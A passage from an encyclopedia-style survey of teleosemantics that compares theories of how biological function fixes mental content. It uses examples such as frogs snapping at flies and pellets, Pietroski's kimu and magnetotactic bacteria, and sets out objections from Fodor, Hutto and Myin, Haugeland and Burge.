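| t | the location of a power source |
| δ, which equals t − r | the distance from the device to the power source |
| a, which depends on δ | the device's velocity |

If t is 7 and r is 3, for example, then δ is 4, and the device moves forward until δ is zero. These correlations explain how it can reach the power source from any point on the line. The value of r also correlates with the activity of the device's sensors, but that correlation helps explain the device's success only if we add that the sensors' activity correlates with the device's position. So r represents the device's position and not the activity of its sensors.

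Some representations work more like maps, in that the relations between their parts mirror relations between things in the world. Shea calls this structural correspondence. His main case study is the "cognitive map" in the rat's hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation. As with correlations, the correspondence has to help explain how the animal performs its task, because any complicated object corresponds in structure to many things that it does not represent.

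This theory does not require a separate consumer, so it can apply to brains in which the same components make and use representations. Some critics think its requirements are so weak that too many systems qualify as having representations. For Shea, the test is whether content explains behaviour, and he argues that content in his sense explains why a system succeeds when its states are correct and fails when they are not.

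### What each theory covers

These theories differ in which states they cover. Neander's conditions apply only to perception. Dretske hoped that more sophisticated representations could be built out of perceptual ones. Shea sets aside conscious states, beliefs and desires to focus on unconscious processing, such as the kind that keeps people upright as they walk. Papineau's earlier theory applies most directly to whole beliefs and desires. Millikan's theory is the broadest, covering animal signals, maps and sentences as well as thoughts.

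Neander could be right about seeing red and Papineau about believing that there is food in the fridge. Millikan's theory is harder to combine with Neander's, because both apply to perception and sometimes assign different contents to the same state. A narrow theory also leaves more to explain. Even if Neander's conditions are correct for RED, they do not explain what makes a thought about next year's taxes a thought about taxes.

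### Combining concepts

Most people have never had the thought that Rover attacked Fluff, but they can have it as soon as they know who Rover and Fluff are. On a combinatorial theory, this is because the thought's content depends on the contents of its parts and how they fit together, which is also why the thought differs from the thought that Fluff attacked Rover. On a non-combinatorial theory, whole thoughts get their content first, and concepts get theirs from the thoughts in which they occur.

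Papineau's earlier theory is non-combinatorial, which makes new desires a problem for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Presumably nobody has wanted this before, so selection cannot have favoured the desire for its effects. A desire for sunny weather is also a problem because, although people have often had it, it has never made the sun come out.

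Papineau can reply that concepts acquire content from their role in basic beliefs and desires, and that people can then recombine them. This seems sensible, but he then has to explain why the belief about the fridge should not get its content by combination too. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that without a principled explanation, his reply would be ad hoc.

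Millikan uses mapping rules to explain new thoughts. Replacing "Fred" with "Ginger" in a sentence corresponds to replacing Fred with Ginger in the situation it represents, just as changing the angle of a bee's dance corresponds to changing the direction of the nectar. But in an essay that Ryder and colleagues discuss, Nicholas Shea argues that a mere mathematical correspondence is too undemanding to explain what Millikan wants it to explain. He offers this as a friendly amendment and thinks something else can provide the explanation.

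Other theorists apply teleosemantics only to the simplest representations and explain the rest as combinations of these. Kim Sterelny, who takes this approach, thinks that a teleological theory of human beliefs and desires would face "appalling difficulties". Concepts can combine into thoughts, as CAT, ON and MAT combine into the thought that the cat is on the mat. Simpler concepts might also combine into a more complex one, as MALE, ADULT and NOT MARRIED might combine into BACHELOR.

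The second kind of combination is controversial, because few concepts can be defined as neatly as BACHELOR. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argue that anyone who thinks concepts are built this way must either draw a principled line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, or accept that the content of each concept depends on the contents of all the others. They reject both options and conclude that hardly any concepts expressed by a single word are composed of simpler ones. Not everyone accepts the argument, but if it is right, a theory of simple representations has to cover far more than colours and shapes.

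### Empty concepts

The concept UNICORN shows why combination matters. Unicorns have never existed, so no state has ever indicated one, the presence of one has never been a Normal condition for anything, and nobody's desire to find one has ever been satisfied. Dretske's, Millikan's and Papineau's theories therefore all have trouble if they apply to UNICORN directly.

One response is that this is the right result, because UNICORN does not refer to anything and a theory of reference need not explain more than that. But the concept of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released, also refers to nothing, yet thinking about phlogiston is different from thinking about unicorns. If the theory explains only reference, something else must explain this difference.

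Treating UNICORN as a combination of simpler concepts is a more satisfying answer, since HORSE and HORN do have suitable histories. But this works only if none of the simplest concepts are empty, and Georges Rey has questioned whether that is true.

Thoughts about the future are a problem mainly for theories that appeal to causes because, as Millikan points out, no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow. This does not refute Neander's theory, which is about perceptual states, and TOMORROW is not one. But it shows that her conditions would have to change before they could cover all concepts. Theories based on use have less difficulty. If someone takes an umbrella because she believes that it will rain tomorrow, the umbrella will be useful only if it does rain, even though tomorrow's rain has no effect on what she believes today.

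## Does a function pick out one content or several?

A frog will snap at almost anything small, dark and moving that crosses its field of vision. In the wild it often catches and eats a fly this way, but it will also snap at an airgun pellet. Some state in the frog's brain connects what it sees with the movement of its tongue. Philosophers who agree about all of this still disagree about what the state represents, and so about when the frog has made a mistake.

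Suppose a frog snaps at 80 flies, 15 other edible insects and 5 pellets. If the perceptual state that triggers the snapping represents flies, 20 of the snaps are mistakes, but if it represents edible insects, only 5 are.

| If the frog's state means | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| "small, dark, moving thing" | 100 | 0 |
| "food" | 95 | 5 |
| "fly" | 80 | 20 |

A teleosemantic theory must choose between these contents by appealing to functions. Critics say it can't, because functions are themselves indeterminate. There are three separate reasons for thinking this. Some properties always occur together, selection can favour a trait for a whole chain of effects, and a state has near causes as well as distant ones.

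### Properties that occur together

Jerry Fodor once devised a teleological theory of content himself, but he soon gave it up and became one of the approach's most persistent critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his main argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that in the frog's habitat all the flies are small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things are flies.
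2. Then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things brought frogs exactly the same benefits.
3. So we can equally well describe the function of the frog's detector as detecting either.
4. If the content depends on which description we choose, it is not a natural fact about the frog.

The standard reply is that selection *for* a property depends on causation, which is why hearts have the function of pumping and not of thumping. Two properties can always occur together even though only one of them helped the trait to spread. This answers Fodor's general argument, but it doesn't settle what the frog represents, because the insects' appearance and their nutritional value both mattered. Ancestral frogs snapped at insects because the insects were small, dark and moving, and benefited because the insects were nutritious.

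Fodor later considered properties that could not occur separately. Any closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, and, he assumes, any creature with a heart has a kidney. We can think of one property without thinking of the other, but how could a history of selection distinguish them? The answer depends on whether the two properties have the same causal powers. Having a heart and having a kidney have different causal powers, so they can play different roles in selection. If having three sides and having three angles have the same causal powers, they may be a single property that people can think of in two ways. In that case, a theory of what thoughts refer to need not distinguish them, though something else has to explain the difference between the thoughts.

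A related worry concerns artificial combinations such as "fly or pellet". If no frog met a pellet while its visual system was evolving, this content fits the past as well as "fly" does. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, follows Kim Sterelny in replying that separating natural properties from contrived ones is a problem for philosophy in general, so it is unfair to hold it against theories of content in particular. This seems right, though it means teleosemantics relies on a distinction it does not explain.

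### A chain of effects

Karen Neander described a harder problem in 1995. In her example, a gene alters the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in its blood. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. The better food makes it healthier and better at escaping predators and attracting mates, so it leaves more offspring. Each of these effects contributed to the gene's success, so none is a side effect like the thumping of the heart. The function of the altered haemoglobin could therefore be to take up oxygen, to get the antelope to better pasture, or to do all of these things.

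The frog's detector also has a chain of effects. It responds to small, dark, moving things, which helps the frog catch them, get nutrients, and so survive and reproduce. Neander's problem is which part of this chain determines the detector's content. She calls contents near the start of the chain, such as "small, dark, moving thing", low, and those further along, such as "food", high. This problem would remain even if many of the small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat were inedible, so solving Fodor's problem does not solve Neander's.

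*Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) reports an analysis by Manolo Martínez in which a higher content makes a state less likely to be true but more valuable to the frog when it is true. Suppose that every insect in the invented example provides one unit of nutrition and a pellet provides none. A state that means "small, dark, moving thing" is then always true, but is worth only 0.95 units on average. A state that means "food" is true 95% of the time and is worth 1 unit when true. A state that means "fly" is also worth 1 unit when true, but it is true only 80% of the time.

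On these assumptions, "fly" is no better than "food" on one measure and worse on the other. Usher (2004) makes a similar point without numbers in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*. He argues that if flies are a better candidate than dark dots because flies helped the frog survive, the same reasoning favors food over flies, since the flies helped by being nutritious, and being a fly is as incidental to that as being dark.

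Nicholas Agar combines the candidates instead of choosing between them. On his view, the state means "small, dark, moving food", which includes all the properties that caused selection to favour the detector. In the invented example, this content gives 5 errors, the same as "food", and the counts would differ only if something edible but large or pale set off the state. But it is hard to say which properties to leave out. Artiga objects that the same reasoning would add "non-poisonous" and "fitness-enhancing", and that scientists do not ascribe contents like this. A theory also has to do more than give determinate contents, since a theory on which every mental state meant that today is Tuesday would do that too.

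Carolyn Price argues that each trait has a single correct function and has proposed principles for finding it. Berent Enç agreed that teleosemantics needs functions to be determinate, but raised problems for her principles. Most theorists instead allow that functions are complex and rely on the other conditions in their theories to pick out one content.

### Food

On Millikan's theory, the frog's state means that there is food, because the system that catches prey has done its job only when food was there. The five snaps at pellets are therefore errors. Millikan stresses that content depends on what the consumer of a representation needs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the consumer's function is open to the same question, because we can describe the frog's motor system as steering it towards food or towards small, dark, moving things. Millikan's appeal to Normal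 conditions, the ones that explain past success, favours "food".

But past success required more than food. An infected fly did the frog no good, and neither did a healthy one if a crow was waiting to eat the frog. If 3 of the 95 insects in the example were infected and a crow was waiting on another 2 occasions, errors would rise from 5 to 10. Neander makes the same objection with male hoverflies, which chase females. Only fertile females that lived long enough to lay eggs helped to spread the male's chasing behaviour. So Millikan's theory seems to imply that a male misrepresents if he chases an infertile female, or one that a bat is about to eat.

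Millikan replies that a representation's content must also be something its producer can detect. But Martínez argues that producers generally can detect these very specific conditions, in the relevant sense of "detect". Papineau tries to limit the content by counting only what the consumer does on its own, which for the frog is to catch flying insects. Bergman asks why the consumer's job isn't to catch *non-poisonous* flying insects, since the frog has no other system for making sure its prey is safe.

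High contents can also be too general. Suppose a frog could tell flies from mosquitoes and had a different state for each, but ate both. Usher argues that the theory could not distinguish the contents of the two states, because the consumer would use both states in the same way.

Artiga tries to repair Millikan's theory by proposing that, among the candidate properties, the content is the one that best explains why the others tend to occur together. His example is a set of neurons in dragonflies that fire only when a target of the right size moves in the right direction. The dragonfly then chases the target and catches it about 95% of the time. If we suppose for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, Millikan's theory leaves several candidates for what the firing represents, including "small thing", "nutritious thing" and "mosquito". Artiga's proposal selects "mosquito", because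 being a mosquito explains why a thing is both small and nutritious, whereas being small does not explain why it is nutritious. Similarly, cystic fibrosis explains why a patient has both inflamed lungs and fertility problems, but these do not explain the cystic fibrosis.

For the frog, this idea would presumably give the content "insect". It seems to exclude "uninfected", since being free of infection does not explain why a thing is small or dark. Artiga developed the idea from Martínez's proposal that contents are natural clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. He thinks Martínez's version is too narrow, because animals may represent properties, such as red, that aren't clusters of this kind.

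Artiga's result is close to what a biologist would say about the frog. But he judges an explanation partly by how many of the other candidate properties it covers, and this number depends on how we list them. His theory therefore needs a principled way to list them as well as an objective notion of explanation.

### What frogs and toads can see

On Neander's theory, the frog's state means roughly "small, dark, moving thing", because the frog's visual system responds to those features and not to nutrients. None of the 100 snaps is therefore an error. The theory still allows for errors, as when something large and looming causes the state. For example, frogs with damage to a brain area called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

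Neander argues that it would be strange to say a frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet, because its visual system is working as it should. People can be mistaken without malfunctioning because they learn and infer, and a good method of inference can lead to a false conclusion. But the frog is presumably hard-wired to respond as it does.

Others see nothing strange in errors of this kind. Artiga's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* gives the example of cockroaches, which have fine hairs near the end of the abdomen that detect moving air. If the air moves fast enough, certain neurons become active and the cockroach runs away. Artiga holds that this activity means that a predator is near, although most of the time there probably isn't one. Selection can favour such a system because failing to notice one predator is much worse than running away unnecessarily. Neander could reply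 that the activity represents fast-moving air, in which case it is usually correct. So the example shows that a system that causes many needless escapes can evolve, which both sides can accept, but it doesn't show that the system misrepresents anything when it causes them.

Neander supports her view with research on toads, which hunt in a similar way. The neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved dummies, such as strips of dark card, in front of toads and recorded how they reacted. Toads treat a strip as prey if it moves lengthwise, as a worm does, but mostly ignore it if it moves sideways, at right angles to its length. Certain cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, respond to worm-like objects and help trigger the toad's attempts to catch them, whether or not the objects are prey.

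Both conditions use the same strip, with the same size, colour and nutritional value, so the toad must be responding to how the strip's shape relates to its movement. If Neander's theory is correct, we can therefore use the experiments to determine what the toad's state represents. They also suggest that "small, dark, moving thing" is too crude for toads, and that the content is closer to "elongated thing moving lengthwise".

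But the experiments cannot show that Neander's theory is correct, because Millikan can accept that shape and movement trigger the state and still hold that its content depends on what made the toad's response useful. Artiga describes a toad that grows up in a laboratory where all the moving black things are nutritious pellets. The toad is wrong all its life if its state means "fly", but right all its life if the state means "food" or represents only what the toad can see. Its behaviour and neural activity are the same in each case, so more measurements of this kind would not show which content the state has. They may still help show which contents are useful in explaining how vision works, where Neander thinks low contents have the advantage.

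### Pietroski's kimu

Paul Pietroski invented a case that separates the cause of a state from the benefit of acting on it more clearly than the frog does. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley below at dawn, so these kimu escape them, and this is the only reason selection favours the mechanism.

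Pietroski thinks B obviously represents red. But on Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf, because that is what made it useful, and the kimu do not represent red at all. Pietroski points out that a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one standing in front of it. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join the crowd.

Millikan accepts that on her theory B means something like "fewer snorf this way". She replies that we have to distinguish the properties a state represents from those that cause it. Otherwise a tortoise could not think there was food in a certain direction, because being nutritious is invisible and cannot cause a visual state. The comparison has some force, but a tortoise also eats the food it finds, whereas a kimu may have no dealings with snorf except to avoid them without knowing it.

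Price defends Millikan's interpretation by arguing that content should make sense of behaviour, and that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see something red. However, people do climb hills to watch the sun rise. Millikan's interpretation also makes it harder to explain why the kimu run towards the flag. Price would have to say that they cannot represent snorf correctly when the snorf are near something red. Pietroski's interpretation explains this behaviour more simply, while Millikan's explains why there are still kimu with the mechanism. Whether the case refutes Millikan therefore depends on which of these facts content is supposed to explain.

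### Near and distant causes

Dretske's example of ocean bacteria raises a different problem. The bacteria contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. This is a case of misrepresentation only if the magnetosomes' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have done so correctly.

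The magnetic field and the sediment are separate things, not two properties of one thing, and the bacteria detect the sediment by means of the field. A fly likewise affects a frog by reflecting light, which forms a pattern on the retina. If the frog's state represents that pattern, the frog makes no errors in the 100 snaps, just as it makes none if the state means "small, dark, moving thing". The same question arose earlier, about whether CAT represents cats or the light they reflect.

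Giving the bacteria a second way of detecting the sediment would not solve the problem. If they could also respond to dim light, their states might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske appealed to learning so that no such list would be complete. Loewer objected that learning stops at death. He suggested that Dretske might count the ways of detecting something that a creature *could* have learned, but was not sure that this would work.

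Millikan answers more directly that the bacteria need to move towards less oxygen, and it makes no difference to them whether the magnetosomes point to magnetic north or to the North Star. So when the bar magnet leads the bacteria upwards, their states are false. Similarly, a pattern of light does not feed a frog. Artiga replies to the objection that light must also be part of the explanation of past success, since no frog could have caught a fly without it. On Artiga's view, we should hold the frog's state fixed and ask what else its response needed to succeed. The light helped only by causing the state, whereas the fly had to be there for the frog to eat.

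This seems to me to be one of the strongest points in favour of theories based on use.

Neander has to rely on her further condition that the visual system responds to the fly by responding to the light. Bergman notes that several critics think this condition fails.

### Accepting several contents

Some teleosemanticists deny that there is a single right answer for simple creatures. Dennett regards this kind of indeterminacy as harmless, and Papineau thinks that contents are indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. Bergman, who defends a similar view, argues that philosophers disagree about what the right content is for the frog, as well as about how a theory should reach it. People expect a content both to make sense of an animal's behaviour, which favours "food", and to reflect what the animal can tell apart, which favours "small, dark, moving thing". But nobody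 suggests that the frog represents distant helicopters. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the frog's state has several contents within a limited range.

On this view, each candidate content sets its own standard of correctness. Of the 100 snaps, the 80 at flies are correct by all three standards in the table, the 15 at other insects by two, and the 5 at pellets by one. The frog can still misrepresent, but whether it has done so may depend on the standard. An error still requires a definite condition that the facts fail to meet, and the view drops only the assumption that each state has a single such condition.

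Bergman originally compared this indeterminacy to vagueness. The word "bald" is useful even though it has no precise boundary. Likewise, a talking frog could plan a hunt after hearing a sentence that was indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there". *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) largely gives up the comparison. The frog's state has a definite list of contents, whereas there seems to be no definite list of acceptable ways to make a word like "tall" precise.

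Bergman now defends the view by asking whether several contents can serve the purposes that one is expected to serve. The frog's state makes it more likely both that there is a speck and that there is an insect, and snapping makes sense given either. So listing both contents gives more information about the state than choosing one. Truth is harder to accommodate, because most philosophers think that a representation is either true or not. Bergman suggests that being correct may differ from being true, but he accepts that he would then have to explain how people can call sentences true. His simple version of teleosemantics also counts the pattern on the frog's retina among the contents, which almost everyone finds implausible, and he leaves open what to do about this.

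Artiga rejects this approach because it would probably also make many unconscious states in the human brain indeterminate, whereas cognitive scientists seem to assign them definite contents. Bergman replies that scientists may name one content because it suits the capacity they are studying. For example, someone studying how frogs survive will talk about insects, while someone studying how frogs process visual information will talk about specks.

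The argument from disagreement is not very strong on its own, since philosophers disagree about many questions that have one right answer. A better reason for accepting several contents is that both sides agree about what triggers the frog's state and why snapping was useful. It is hard to see what further fact about the frog could make "food" right and "small, dark, moving thing" wrong.

### Beliefs and desires

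It would be much worse if human thoughts were indeterminate in this way. Suppose a woman notices something small and dark moving across her kitchen floor. If she wants a clean floor, she may sweep it up, but she will not eat it when she is hungry unless she also believes it is food. Believing that something is small, dark and moving and believing that it is food lead to different actions when combined with different desires. The frog's state leads only to snapping, so its behaviour does not distinguish the two contents.

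Papineau uses this difference to argue that a system of beliefs and desires makes contents determinate. On his account, a belief's content is the condition that ensures the satisfaction of whatever desires it combines with. Bergman finds this too strict, and points out that it works only if desires already have determinate contents. It is not obvious that they do. People may want sex and not babies, although babies mattered to selection, so the choice between high and low contents arises for desires too.

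Bergman's own argument depends on how a state interacts with other states. A belief can result from many kinds of evidence, so it has no single sensory trigger that could be its content. To argue that its content isn't a list of triggers either, he imagines a frog that learns to ignore small, dark, moving things when they follow the pop of an airgun. If the frog's state meant "small, dark, moving thing", learning would have made the frog miss some of the things the state represents, even though it had become better at finding food. It is more natural to say that the state was about flies, or edible things, all along. Bergman admits that the argument is not conclusive, because the content might have changed as the frog learned.

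This excludes low contents but not overly specific high ones, such as "uninfected fly". To exclude those too, Bergman argues that a belief can contribute to any number of actions, so its content cannot be whatever one particular action needs to succeed. The common feature of all its uses is that they normally depend on the belief being true. If this is right, a theory can give a human belief a single content even if it gives the frog's state several.

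The difference between frogs and people is probably one of degree. Real frogs have states that motivate them as well as states that inform them, use several visual cues, and adjust their strike to the distance and angle of the prey. But apart from some simple habituation, they cannot learn new ways to recognise or use flies. We should therefore expect contents to become gradually more determinate as animals become more flexible.

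A different kind of indeterminacy may remain even for human beliefs. Martínez's example is the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano during its eruption. No one could have acted successfully on that belief, and many rules would assign the same contents to all the beliefs that did help our ancestors but different contents to this one. Bergman expects that teleosemantics can provide a reason to prefer the right rule, but he has not yet said what that reason is.

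## Do selected functions give truth conditions, or only reliable responses?

The dispute over whether a frog's state means "fly" or "food" assumes that the state means something, which some philosophers deny. They agree that selection shaped frogs to snap at insects and that snapping at a pellet is a failure of some kind, but they think it is more like a heart's failure to pump than a false belief.

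### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend radical enactivism, the view that basic cognition consists of an organism's interactions with its surroundings and involves no content. They regard teleosemantics as the most promising naturalistic theory of content, but they think it fails. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, call the difficulty it faces the Hard Problem of Content. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

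1. A state has content only if it represents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate.
2. Naturalistic theories of content try to explain this using correlations, structural correspondences and biological functions.
3. Correlations and correspondences set no standard of truth. The number of rings in a tree correlates with its age, but the rings can't be wrong about it.
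4. Biological functions do set a standard, but only for whether an organism responds to the right things.
5. Adding this standard to correlations and correspondences does not produce a standard of truth.
6. So these theories do not explain content.

Teleosemanticists can accept the first three premises, so the argument depends on the fourth and fifth.

Hutto and Myin keep much of the teleosemantic explanation. They agree that selection explains why the frog's snapping is directed at insects, and that a correspondence between the frog's states and the insects explains why the snapping often succeeds. They call this directedness without content "Ur-intentionality", and argue that it explains everything basic cognition does, so there is no reason to add content.

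Hutto and Myin hold that content arises only when creatures master certain social practices, especially those involving language. This would be circular if people needed contentful thoughts to learn the practices, but they reply that Ur-intentionality is enough. Other critics say that the hard problem of content applies to social practices too. Hutto and Myin answer that they can draw on more sciences than their rivals, including anthropology and developmental psychology. This gives them more places to look for a solution, but they still need one. A community can correct people who speak differently from everyone else, but it is not obvious why this should set a standard of truth rather than just conformity.

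### Mann and Pain's reply

Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, argue that Hutto and Myin conflate two requirements. One is that contentful states can be true or false. The other is intensionality (with an "s"), which means that a state represents its object in a particular way, so that two states can represent the same object differently. Mann and Pain think Millikan's theory meets the first and does not have to meet the second.

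The teleosemantic case for truth conditions depends on the difference between a correlation and a mapping rule. Tree rings correspond to years because of how trees grow, not because the rings are made for anyone to use. But dancing bees and watching bees evolved together, and the mapping rule for the dance depends on what the watching bees need. If a dance directs them to a field without nectar, there is still a place where nectar was supposed to be. Millikan therefore starts with functions rather than adding them to a correlation. The functions determine which correspondence is supposed to hold, and this is the dance's truth condition.

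This also gives us a reason to reject the fourth premise. If a bee's nervous system misfires and the bee produces a dance that happens to lead to nectar, the dance is true even though the bee wasn't working properly. A bee that works perfectly will still produce a false dance if someone removes the flowers after it leaves them. So the theory's standard for whether a dance is true differs from its standard for whether a bee is working properly.

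The reply works for only some versions of teleosemantics. Mann and Pain accept that Dretske and Neander can be read as adding functions to correlations, and they don't try to show that correlations plus functions are enough for content.

Hutto and Myin could accept all these facts about bees and still refuse to call the dances true or false. Mann and Pain worry that the dispute would then be merely verbal. To avoid this, Hutto and Myin have to name something that truth requires and the bees lack, and they propose intensionality.

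Mann and Pain explain the requirement with a story about Fred, who doesn't know that his neighbour Sam Clemens is Mark Twain. Fred is only mildly interested when he reads in the newspaper that Twain has died, but he is upset when the grocer later tells him that Clemens has died. His two beliefs have the same truth condition, so the truth condition alone can't explain why only the second upsets him. The traditional solution, from Gottlob Frege, is that the beliefs present the man in different ways and that these ways are part of their content.

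Millikan holds instead that Fred's two beliefs have the same content but differ in how they are built in his mind. He has two mental items for keeping track of one man, which she calls "unicepts". He uses one when he hears the name "Twain", and the other when he meets his neighbour or hears the name "Clemens". Only the second is connected with his beliefs about his neighbour, so only the grocer's news upsets him.

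This answers the puzzle about Fred well. But Hutto and Myin also raise intensionality because biology seems unable to settle whether the frog represents its prey as a fly or as food. Unicepts do not help with this, because "fly" and "food" pick out different conditions, as an edible beetle is food but not a fly. When Mann and Pain say that the frog's signal is true if the moving dot is a fly and false if it is a shadow, they rely on some solution to this problem of indeterminacy. So their reply shows how a function could give a state a truth condition, but not that it gives the frog's state exactly one.

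### Can a whole species be wrong?

John Haugeland argued in 1998 that biological norms do not allow for the kind of error that truth does. He imagines a species of bird that eats butterflies. Most of the poisonous butterflies are yellow, and the birds have evolved a mechanism that stops them attacking yellow ones. An unusual pattern of red and green stripes also triggers the mechanism, although striped butterflies are generally edible. Haugeland thinks we cannot say that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because every normal bird of the species responds this way. Under biological norms, we can call one bird abnormal compared with the others, but we can't say that the whole species is wrong, even though everyone can be wrong about what is true.

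In Haugeland's own account, representing something truly or falsely requires a commitment to treating objects as consistent. For example, someone who cares what colour a butterfly really is can look again, use an instrument or analyse its wings. Mann and Pain reply that Haugeland never shows that this commitment isn't itself a matter of function, perhaps one that comes from learning or cultural evolution.

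Another, more direct reply is that an etiological function is what a mechanism was selected for, not whatever normal members of a species do. Selection favoured this mechanism because it kept birds away from poison. On Millikan's theory, its activity therefore means something like "poisonous", and every bird that avoids an edible striped butterfly has misrepresented the butterfly. On Neander's theory, selection favoured the mechanism for responding to yellow, and the response to stripes is a side effect, so every bird misrepresents the stripes as yellow. The whole species can therefore be wrong on either theory. Haugeland's argument is stronger against a theory that defines functions by how members of a species typically behave.

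### Burge on accuracy and survival

Tyler Burge agrees that animals represent things, but he denies that biological function explains what representing is. In *Perception* (2014), he distinguishes psychological representation, which by its nature has conditions for being accurate, from looser notions based on information, causation or function. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he says that biological explanations of function and psychological explanations that center on accuracy "are different types of explanation". Selection favours whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, and this practical success is not the same as accuracy.

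Suppose a frog sees a fly as 5 centimetres away when it is 5.2 centimetres away, but catches it anyway because the frog's tongue is wide and sticky. Another frog sees exactly where a fly is but misses it because its tongue slips. If accuracy were the same as biological success, the first frog's slightly inaccurate state would count as accurate, and the second frog's accurate state would count as inaccurate.

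Teleosemantics ties a state's content to what explained past successes, not to whether the animal benefits now. It therefore allows an animal to benefit from acting on a false belief, as Papineau's thirsty monkey does.

The first frog still raises a difficulty. If its tongue tolerates small errors, perhaps the condition that explains its past success is that the fly is *about* 5 centimetres away. In that case the state was accurate, and the theory can't account for errors too small to affect the catch. A defender could appeal to the whole set of states that represent distance. If frogs are more likely to catch a fly the closer it is to the distance they aim for, a rule that pairs each state with one exact distance may explain their success better than a looser rule. But this depends on how frogs' tongues work, so it would not help in every case.

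Graham (2014), in *The function of perception*, argues that Burge has at best shown that content does not reduce to biological function. Perception could still have the function of representing reliably, because doing so helps us survive. This answers the claim that selection can't favour accuracy, but it doesn't explain what makes perceptual states represent anything, which most teleosemanticists hoped to explain by appealing to functions. Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, goes further and finds all three of Burge's arguments against reducing content to function unconvincing.

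Millikan complains that Burge never says what accuracy requires beyond the correspondences that Millikan herself describes. Mann and Pain repeat the complaint but report Peter Schulte's comment that it is not entirely fair, because Burge treats content as something that psychology discovers and explains. Burge does not need to define accuracy to point out that psychologists rely on the notion. But the fact that two sciences, such as chemistry and physics, give different types of explanation does not show that the facts one describes are independent of those the other describes.

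### Does everything with a function represent?

Burge also thinks that, on theories based on function, too many things count as representations. Teleosemantics has been applied to the magnets that guide certain bacteria away from oxygen. If these magnets represent something, it may seem that everything with a function does.

No major version of teleosemantics implies that having a function is enough for having content. Hearts have functions, but Mann and Pain point out that neither blood nor the pumping of it has content. Millikan's theory also requires a producer and a consumer of the signal, but many things that hardly seem mental meet this condition. The pancreas releases insulin when blood sugar is high, and muscle cells respond by taking up sugar. The pancreas and the muscles evolved to work together, so on Millikan's theory insulin should mean something like "blood sugar is high".

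We could be stricter about what counts as a consumer. In a passage quoted in *Evolving Enactivism*, Cao (2012) observes that a single neuron responds only to regularities and rewards in its immediate surroundings. Evolution has coordinated these with things outside the animal, but the neuron does not interact with those things. This is a reason to deny that one neuron's signal to another is about flies. Hutto and Myin extend the point to all neural activity. Their extension seems too quick, because the frog's motor system, unlike a single neuron, has the function of catching things outside the frog. Insulin also still has content under the stricter condition, as long as representations can be about the inside of the body.

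Another possibility is to require flexibility. For Burge, perception begins with perceptual constancies, the capacities to perceive a property as the same despite large changes in how it affects the senses. For example, a door looks rectangular as it swings open, although its image on the retina changes shape. By contrast, a bacterium's magnet just lines up with the field. Dretske's appeal to learning had a similar purpose, and Shea requires a system to achieve its outcomes in response to different inputs. But flexibility comes in degrees, so we need a reason to think it matters to representation.

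The reason may be that only flexible systems behave in ways we need content to explain. The pull of the magnetic field is enough to explain where the bacterium goes, and saying that its magnets represent something adds little. But the retinal images of the door may have nothing simple in common except that they come from a rectangular door. We have to mention the door's shape to explain why they all lead to the same state and why that state is useful.

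The neuroscientist Eric Thomson made a similar argument in reply to Hutto and Myin, using the example of how birds learn to sing. A young bird listens to an adult's song and may then not sing for months. It sings badly at first but gradually comes to match the song it heard. Deafened birds never learn to match it. Thomson explained this by proposing that the bird has stored a representation of the song and compares its own singing with it. Myin answered that hearing the song changed the bird's brain in a specific way, and that the resulting correspondence between brain and song explains the learning without any content.

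Thomson's description has an advantage when birds sing the wrong song. One bird may remember the song correctly but practise badly, while another practises well but has misremembered it. It is natural to say that only the first bird's memory is accurate. Myin could instead say that the second bird's brain failed to correspond to the song as it was supposed to, but that is very close to what Millikan means by misrepresentation.

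Some philosophers accept that representation is common. Artiga defends this kind of view in *Liberal Representationalism* (2016). It is less strange than it sounds, because a system can have states with content without having beliefs, let alone being conscious. But if insulin has content, then the fact that a system has states with content is only weak evidence that it has a mind.

### The presupposition argument

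Suppose that functions can give a state a truth condition. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics still can't explain how anything came to represent in the first place. Wu is interested in states with three features. They stand for something, the system uses them in a way that depends on what they are about, and they can be wrong in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation. The argument can be put like this:

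1. Teleosemantics gives content to a state only if the state belongs to a system that uses it to guide behaviour, and selection favoured the mechanism that produces it because of this use.
2. A system organised in this way is already using its states as representations.
3. So teleosemantics can explain what the states of such a system represent, but not how the system came to represent anything.

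Wu compares the problem to explaining the first thing that could replicate by appealing to genetic replication. Explaining the organised use of states in the same way would assume an earlier organised use, and so on. Wu does not claim that natural selection itself involves representation, or that teleosemantics is wrong about what determines content.

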